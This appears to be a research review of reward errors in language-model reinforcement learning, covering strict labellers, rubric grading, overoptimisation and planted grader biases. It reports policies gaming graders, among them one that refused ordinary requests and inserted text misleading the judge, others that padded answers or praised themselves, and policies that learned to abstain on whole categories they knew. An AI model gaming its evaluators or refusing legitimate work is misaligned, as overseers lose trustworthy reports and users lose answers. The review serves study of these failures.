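A developer who looked only at the first three columns might well choose the third row, since it has a third as many wrong answers as the second row and nearly the same true reward. Those columns don't show that the policy has given up 42% of one category.

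The loss is hard to see in the averages because the category is small. The 750 ordinary test questions include only 11 former-state capitals that Llama knows, so refusing all of them raises the abstention rate by 1.5 percentage points. Changes on other questions can hide even that increase. In the lenient test with twelve hand-set verdicts, the policies that had lost the category abstained on 6% of test questions, compared with 8% for those that had kept it. The reward measured by the answer key fell from 74.1 to 71.4, but the drop doesn't show which questions caused it.

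Strict labellers affect which correct answers a policy withholds more than how many. Policies trained with strict labellers withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections that abstained equally often. Yue and Vance therefore advise developers to count rejections by kind of question. A majority vote of five labellers, set to the same strictness, did not prevent the loss of correct answers.

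### Rewarding agreement with the policy's own samples

If the policy learns little from a grader's knowledge of individual answers, a grader with no such knowledge might do nearly as well. Yue and Vance had the untrained model answer every training question 32 times. An answer given at least 20 times became the key for that question. If no answer reached 20, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The key stayed fixed throughout training and required no human labels or separate labeller.

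Policies trained with this reward earned a true reward 0.2 points lower than those trained with the answer key, on average across six combinations of policy and question set (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). In five of the six, they came within 0.7 points of the answer key's result or beat it. They also kept answering most questions about former-state capitals, with Qwen refusing 9% and Llama 11%. When the researchers required all 32 samples to agree, those rates rose to 24% and 59%, so a strict vote can also lead a policy to refuse much of a category.

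The sixth combination, Qwen on TriviaQA, fell 3.4 points below the answer key because the model was overconfident. An answer is worth giving only if it is right more than half the time. Here, answers reached that level when about 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time, but the reward treated them as correct. After training, the policy abstained on only 12% of new questions. Raising the required agreement to 27 samples closed the gap with the answer key.

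Choosing this number requires labelled questions, and a small set gives only a rough estimate. With 100 labels, the estimate for Qwen on TriviaQA ranged from 15 to 31 agreeing samples. The method also scored lower than the best graders. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher on average, and a Qwen labeller that could see the reference answer scored 3.1 points higher. With either grader at its default threshold, the policies lost none of the capitals.

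Results from longer training are less encouraging. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, including several of methods that reward a policy for agreeing with the majority of its current answers. In one long run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the training score kept rising. Yue and Vance fixed the votes in advance and stopped after 120 steps, so their results don't show whether a longer run would stay stable.

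Another option is to leave the labeller at its ordinary threshold and raise the reward for answering "I don't know". With a reward of 0.85 for abstaining, the policies lost no more former-state capitals than policies trained with the answer key did at the same abstention rate. But the labeller still accepted many wrong answers. The Qwen policy trained with the Qwen labeller answered 33% of questions wrongly, about twice the rate with the answer key.

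### Limits of the experiments

The main policies had 7 to 8 billion parameters and gave answers a few words long. The effect was weaker in runs with three smaller models. Both lost categories come from PopQA. Most conditions had only two to six runs, and results could vary widely between runs. With the Qwen labeller at the lenient setting, the share of former-state capitals refused ranged from 10% to 68%.

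The finding that knowledge survives depends partly on the KL penalty. With the penalty, 8% to 17% of answers to new questions differed from the untrained model's, compared with 22% to 94% without it. In two Llama runs with a lenient labeller and no penalty, accuracy fell from 75% to 39% even when the policy had to answer.

Yue and Vance have not shown the same effect in open-ended writing. They had two labellers score the untrained models' replies to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests. The labellers' rejections of harmless replies were not concentrated in any category, so the task could not test whether category-level refusal would spread, and they trained no policy on it. A labeller of essays or advice might still reject good answers on one topic, but the policy could also respond in ways other than answering or abstaining.

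### False rejections in mathematical reasoning

In mathematics, a fixed program often compares the policy's final answer with a reference, and it can reject a right answer because of how it is written. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that such programs rejected 14% of right answers on average. The rate was higher for stronger models, which solved more complex problems. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used programs on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equal to the reference. The strictest program accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. For one common setup, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle.

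Labellers that work without a reference can also reject right answers because they solve the problem themselves and get it wrong. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that false rejections became more common as problems got harder, and that 39% of those on hard problems involved this mistake.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how false rejections affect training. They collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found only one wrong. Differences in language were the most common cause of the false rejections, followed by formatting and notation.

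These errors remove useful training signal. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a question if all its answers get the same reward. Early in training, the checker found no right answer among the policy's eight attempts on 50% of questions, whereas the language models found none on 35%. On the 15% of questions that make up the difference, the policy had solved a difficult problem at least once but received no credit.

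Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to recheck only the answers that the program rejected. This added about 6% to the training time. The average score on four mathematics tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from a new test whose answers are hard to check, and its score on one established test fell slightly. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false-acceptance rate is unreported. A second check of this kind can only add acceptances, so it may accept wrong answers that the program had rejected.

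False rejections usually do less harm than false acceptances. In one code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates always added up to 0.7. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

Policies can also learn to avoid some false rejections. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models, Qwen and OLMo, on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than with an accurate checker.

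These policies could earn the reward by putting the right answer in another form. Llama could not do this for former-state capitals, because the labeller would reject "Rome" in any form. If a checker rejects every answer in a subject, the policy learns to abstain when abstaining earns 0.5, but learns nothing there when abstaining earns zero, because all the rewards are then zero.

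## Errors when grading against a written rubric

When a task has no single correct answer, developers often base the reward on a rubric. The reward can be wrong because the labeller misjudges a criterion or because the rubric omits something that matters. A better labeller misjudges fewer criteria but can't make up for missing ones.

### How rubric rewards work

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of the weighted sum that also covers undesirable properties. These have negative weights, but only the size of each weight enters the formula:

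reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a rubric on treating a minor burn gives 5 points for advising cool running water, 3 for a clean dressing and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. It also has a weight of −5 for recommending butter, which is scored as 5 points for not recommending it. An answer that mentions the water and the doctor, but neither a dressing nor butter, earns (5 + 2 + 5) / 15 = 0.80. If the labeller wrongly credits the dressing, the reward rises to 1.00. An answer that omits the cool water but gets everything else right still earns 0.67.

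*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) explains why rubrics looked less open to bias than other forms of verdict. The labeller sees one answer at a time, so there is no order to favour, and it gives a yes or no rather than a score on a numerical scale. The paper tests whether rubrics also remove self-preference, using criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or a unit test for code. It compares how often each of 12 labellers wrongly passed its own failed answers with how often it wrongly passed failed answers from unrelated models.

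On the writing instructions, most labellers were about as likely to pass their own failures as other models'. Self-preference there was much weaker with rubrics than in paired comparisons, but about the same as with a single overall score. On the code tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as other models', and GPT-OSS-120B was 6 times as likely. GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97% accurate overall, so both error rates behind its ratio were low. Some of the gap on code may come from a model repeating its original mistake when it grades, rather than from favouritism, as with the mathematics problems discussed earlier.

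### When the labeller misjudges a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the labeller and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect the reward. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

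The researchers wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned was real. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the labeller credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. This estimate is conservative because it counts only unanimous rejections.

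| Labeller | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The starting rate was as high as 39%, even though the labeller agrees with the panel on 83% of verdicts, because most criteria were unmet at the start. The panel gave the untrained policy only about a quarter of the available medical points. False acceptances made up 10% of all GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts, so roughly a third of the credits it gave were already wrong.

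The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved at first. Its medical reward, as scored by the panel, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then levelled off, while the labeller's own score kept rising. A measure computed from the policy's own probabilities, which needs no panel, stopped improving at about the same time. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and then slipped to 27.7. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 31.6. Under GPT-4o-mini, exploitation rose by about 25 percentage points in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters alike, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

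The panel also makes mistakes. The researchers compared its verdicts with about 3,200 expert labels in each field, using macro-F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger labeller, matched the experts about as well, scoring 80.2 and 80.1, so part of its 15% to 21% exploitation rate may be disagreement between equally good graders. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The increase under GPT-4o-mini is better evidence of exploitation, because the graders stayed the same while the policy moved towards answers that only the labeller accepted. Each condition had only one training run, but Wang and colleagues have reproduced reward hacking by adding known biases to a rubric labeller.

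### Three ways of giving too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. One criterion in their data requires the answer to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table pairs this criterion with hypothetical answers.

| Error | Share of cases | Answer that the labeller wrongly credits |
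|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Says plasma grows more than red cell mass, but doesn't mention dilution |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Says mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and leaves the labeller to infer the cause |
| Matching the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | Says only that the body makes more blood during pregnancy |

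GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. This suggests that the errors come from the difficulty of checking criteria rather than from one model's peculiarities, although language models also sorted the errors into types. The most common error was accepting a criterion that was only partly met. The grading prompt already told the labeller to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so a plain instruction does not prevent this error.

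### When the rubric leaves something out

A labeller can apply every criterion correctly and still reward the worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with a version trained on medical prompts with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three models judged both models' answers to 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without it.

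The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that it meets by being free of errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is harder than listing the facts it should include. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from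 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubric-free verdict is open to doubt. No physicians compared the two sets of answers, and the judges were instructed to count false claims and mark down padding, which steered them towards the faults of long answers. The trained model also did better on HealthBench's physician-written criteria. On HealthBench prompts, the rubric-free judges' overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. A majority of these judges preferred the original on 57% of the prompts where both methods produced a clear winner.

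The rubric-free judges are still the better guide to overall quality, because a rubric score doesn't drop when an answer has a fault that no criterion covers. A separate count of factual claims partly supports them. As the policy met more of the "contains something" criteria, its answers made more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. Someone who wants a thorough overview might accept the extra errors, but a patient who acts on one of the false claims would be worse off. How much overall quality declined will remain uncertain until experts compare the answers.

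*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern using physician criteria that the training had not used. The trained policy covered more of its rubric, but its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. The paper attributes this to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important decision by adding unrequested advice. Its remedy groups the criteria without rewording them and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the burn example, if the cool water and the dressing were grouped together, an answer that included only the dressing would get no credit for that group. Grouping recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening answers recovered almost none, so length was not the main problem in that experiment.

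### Checking many rules at once

Adding criteria for faults the rubric misses makes it longer, and a labeller may judge a rule differently when it appears in a long list. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) calls this multi-rule inconsistency. In one case, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it checked that rule along with 56 others. In another case, from the paper's project page, an assistant urged a tipsy passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this encouraged illegal behaviour when given only the rule against doing so, but labelled it safe behaviour when given all the rules.

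The researchers gave six labellers 500 exchanges and 57 short rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Each labeller checked every rule in a separate call and also checked the whole list in one call. They coded a violation as 1, "unsure" as 0.5 and no violation as 0. Breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, so a consistent labeller should satisfy

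verdict on the whole ruleset = highest verdict on any single rule

The inconsistency rate is the share of exchanges for which this equation fails. It was roughly 10% to 30% with two randomly chosen rules and 40% to 80% with all 57, depending on the labeller.

The presence of other rules changed how the labellers judged each rule. Between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, almost always towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on matters of style, such as being warm, but labellers were also more lenient about preventing imminent real-world harm, a rule with the highest authority in the Model Spec. When labellers had to write down a verdict for each rule before judging the whole list, their overall verdict almost always matched what they had written, so the problem was not simply in combining the verdicts.

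Part of the growth with list length may come from false alarms accumulating. If each separate check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 57 checks would produce at least one 68% of the time. The shifts on individual rules don't depend on this accumulation, so they are better evidence that context matters. These rules have no answer key, so the experiment doesn't show that the stricter, separate verdicts are correct.

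A language model can reach different verdicts on a rubric's criteria when it judges them together instead of one at a time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two methods using Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. They agreed on 89% of individual verdicts, but on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Repeating a judgment the same way with a different random seed gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so chance explains little of the disagreement.

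*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) checks criteria one at a time by default to avoid halo effects, in which the judgment of one quality influences the judgment of others. This requires one call per criterion, and the gain in accuracy may be small. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical criteria separately, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when labellers saw one criterion at a time.

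Liao and colleagues tried several fixes:

- Requiring a written verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency in three labellers but increased it in two.
- Stating which rules take priority also helped three labellers and made two worse.
- Training Gemma 4 31B to make its overall verdict match its own separate verdicts cut the inconsistency rate from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules.
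- RuleForge, a program in which one model rewrites unclear rules while another looks for ambiguous cases, produced two rulesets that made 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges consistent. Each made 4.0% inconsistent. Both rulesets added explicit priorities and exceptions.

The training and the rewritten rules worked best, but the researchers tested each on only one or two models. They did not train a policy on the more consistent verdicts, so the effect on a policy's behaviour is unknown.

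### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric normally stays the same throughout training, so a policy that finds an easy way to satisfy a criterion such as "well organised" earns that credit at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less dependable. At each training step, it ignores about 30% or 50% of the criteria at random and computes the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. Every answer to the same prompt gets the same subset, because GRPO compares those answers with each other. The method needs no extra labeller calls.

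Randomly dropping rubric criteria doesn't change which answers score higher on average, but it makes some leads less reliable. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. The first lead is either 4 or 0, while the second is between 1 and 3 seven times out of eight. Noisy rewards slow learning, so training should favour broad improvements over tricks that satisfy one criterion. This explanation is an intuition and has not been proven.

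Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the labeller, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. The table shows the average score Claude gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600, as a percentage.

| Field and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
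| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The main benefit of dropping criteria is a slower decline in scores. In medicine, the 8B policies peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. In science, they peaked at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it, and by step 600 the scores had fallen by 21.5 and 16.4 points, respectively. A developer who could spot the peak and stop training there would get most of the benefit without dropout.

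The medical gains may also be due to chance. With half the criteria dropped, the first 4B medical run scored 26.2%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, but a second run scored only 23.1%. The 8B science policy's gain of 7 points is more convincing, and the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected also fell for that policy, from 37.3% to 29.5%.

Randomly dropping criteria from a rubric works less well when some of them are near-duplicates. If three criteria state the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight, while dropping them as a block removes the requirement half the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six settings, but the 4B medical setting was repeated, and independent dropout scored higher in the other pair of runs.

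Dropping too many criteria can be harmful. With 60% dropped, the 8B medical policy scored 27.7%, slightly below the run without dropout. The score was lower still, at 27.0%, when more weight was given to the criteria on which a prompt's answers differed most, perhaps because this strengthened the reward for the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

### Repairing rubrics before training

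Dropout reuses the existing criteria, so it can't supply a missing one. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training starts. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer earns full reward.

RubricArmor has one language model write an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. A labeller confirms that the answer earns full reward, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria remain intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

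Across nine test sets of paired answers, where one answer in each pair was known to be better, the repaired rubrics gave that answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt and 74.0% for those from the strongest competing method. In one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

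Having the attacking model write deliberately flawed answers was an important part of the method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the model only described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects.

The researchers then used rubrics for 2,000 prompts to train three small Qwen policies. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, often by a small margin. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the strongest competing method reached 22.8%. For Qwen3-4B, RubricArmor scored 42.4% and the next best method scored 42.2%.

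GPT-4.1 scored all these benchmarks, and the researchers did not measure exploitation during training. The results therefore show better rubrics and somewhat better benchmark scores, but they are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The repairs depend on the judge that confirms each defect. If the judge fails to detect a false medical claim, for example, the rubric gains no criterion against that claim.

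## How training finds and amplifies a labeller's errors

A static test measures a labeller on a fixed set of answers, but training makes the model produce more of the answers the labeller scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. An error that barely affects the test result can therefore come to determine most of the reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in 500 contains a pattern that the labeller always wrongly accepts. On a sample of the policy's current answers, this flaw lowers the labeller's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. If each training step multiplies the odds of the pattern by 1.05, it appears in 2% of answers after 48 steps, 21% after 100 and 97% after 200. Someone reading the outputs would notice little for a long time and then see the pattern spread to most answers.

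### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means training against a proxy reward past the point where the true reward stops rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores the gold model gave those policies.

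The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly errors reduce it. The predicted gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times the distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could train against them for longer before the gold score fell.

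Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to errors that grow as the policy's outputs become less like those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within the original data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy keeps adding words after they have stopped helping. Simple random noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then choosing answers with a higher proxy reward delivers, on average, half of the apparent gain. The true reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never drops.

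A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not raise the gold score it could reach at a given distance from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this picture. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

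√(the smaller of K and ln M)

where K is the KL divergence that training allows and M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data and the reward models had up to 4 billion parameters.

In both studies, the model that labels the data also defines the true reward. The results therefore describe what goes wrong when a reward model imperfectly copies a labeller that is correct by definition. If the labeller has a bias, more data only makes the reward model copy that bias more exactly.

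### Which error the policy exploits first

A policy can't learn to exploit an error until it writes an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two requirements in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those that the labeller accepts

If a policy writes 256 responses per step, 1.5% of them contain a pattern, and the labeller accepts 80% of those, the policy receives about three rewards per step for responses with that pattern.

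The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on mathematics problems with seven different labellers, all of which could see the correct answer. They studied 14 kinds of empty response, such as a stray symbol or a stock opening phrase with no solution after it. The untrained policy wrote these in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to write each kind at a chosen rate. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one kind. The first kind it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

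A labeller's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One labeller, fine-tuned to check answers, scored 97.9% on a static test, compared with 93.3% for the original model. But it also accepted the empty responses more often. On hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs, but exploited the original in only one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and the way GRPO rescales rewards may explain why. In the version these runs used, an accepted answer receives an adjusted reward of about +2.47 if the labeller accepts only one of eight answers, but about +0.54 if it accepts six. A wrongly accepted answer therefore has the largest effect on problems where the policy rarely produces other accepted answers.

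Exposure predicts only which pattern is exploited first, because another that the labeller accepts more often can replace it later. The experiment also relied on planted patterns. The three control runs without them showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so the results don't show how often larger models would find such flaws on their own.

### Adding a known bias to a clean labeller

In ordinary training, nobody can see how much of a score comes from bias. Wang and colleagues made this visible in CHERRL, a training environment with two labellers, both copies of Qwen3.5-27B. One scores each answer against a rubric. The other looks for a single feature and returns 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on

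reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

A language model still assigns the clean score, so "clean" means only that the score includes no deliberate bonus. The features were particular words, warm closing remarks, praise for the answer itself and a fixed layout. The researchers tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, for a total of eight settings.

The researchers date the start of hacking from two signals. One is the average difference between the full reward and the clean score, which shows how often the policy earns the bonus. The other is how common the feature is among the highest-scoring answers. They smooth both signals and find the earliest step at which both exceed chosen thresholds. Since any single choice of thresholds would be arbitrary, they repeat this with 12 combinations and take the most common date. The lowest threshold for the reward difference,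 0.08, corresponds to 16% of answers earning the bonus. In five of the six runs with hacking, the 12 dates fell within 46 steps of one another. In the sixth, where the policy learned the fixed layout gradually, the dates spanned 142 steps.

The table shows these six runs. The last column gives the score on a separate test of the same ability (IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for health).

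| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Warm closing remarks | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |

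The odds ratio measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers early in training, before hacking begins. It divides the odds that a good answer contains the feature by the odds that any other answer does. If self-praise appears in 10% of good answers and 17% of the rest, the ratio is about 0.54. Features with higher ratios generally took over sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that as ordinary training makes good answers more common, it also makes the features that accompany them more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus.

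Within each task, the order of the dates matches this explanation exactly. But there are only six runs, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is overall. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that frequency matters too, especially in CHERRL, where almost every occurrence should earn the bonus.

No hacking appeared when the bonus was for warm closing remarks in instruction following or for the fixed layout in health answers. The researchers suspect these features were too rare for the policy to find in the available time. On health questions, however, the policy was heavily exploiting the bonus for warm remarks by step 68, so a labeller's bias can be harmless on one task and quickly exploited on another.

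Once hacking began, its speed depended partly on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout only 66% of the time and each of the other features at least 95% of the time, and the layout spread most slowly. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made little difference to the speed. GRPO's rescaling may contribute to this, because it weakens the link between bonus size and update size.

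Hacking also made the policies less capable. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. Every policy that hacked scored below the matching policy trained without a bonus. The self-praise policies did worst, ending well below the untrained model, although self-praise was the last habit to emerge. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, often didn't reflect the damage. The self-praise policy trained on instructions scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge is also biased towards the learned habits.

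### Similar test scores, different training results

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that labellers pick up when they learn to imitate a stronger model, whereas CHERRL's biases were planted. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores that gpt-oss-120b gave to general chat answers. Some labellers gave a score directly, while others learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained policies on the labellers' scores and had gpt-oss-120b grade the trained policies.

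The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, multiplied by 100.

| Labeller | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as hacking set in |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell as hacking set in |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

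The 14B labeller looked better than the 4B one on the static test, but the 4B one did better in training. Larger labellers without reasoning delayed the hacking but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

The policies trained with reasoning labellers had not become better assistants either. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. The researchers read the outputs of the strongest policy, a Llama 3.1 8B model, and found that it refused ordinary requests and added text that misled the grader about the request and the quality of the reply. Changing the grading instructions to target this behaviour did not help gpt-oss-120b detect it.

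The policy's outputs also misled GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing questions, GPT-4.1 preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's outputs about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. The policy scored lower on the benchmark's hard prompts, at 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning labeller that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on those prompts.

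A likely explanation is that the reasoning labellers learned some of gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its reasoning. Exploiting these would fool both models, while gpt-oss-120b can still detect tricks that work only on the smaller labeller. Reasoning labellers trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores but not its reasoning led to the usual hacking, which supports this explanation, but they also agreed slightly less with gpt-oss-120b, so the comparison doesn't settle the cause. The policy also matters, since the two Qwen policies did not reach the same scores on Arena-Hard.

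### An accidental case

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes reward hacking that arose by accident in an experiment on combining rewards. In one of 16 runs, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. Around step 400, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had never trained on, began to rise from about 5% to about 95%, as judged by GPT-4o.

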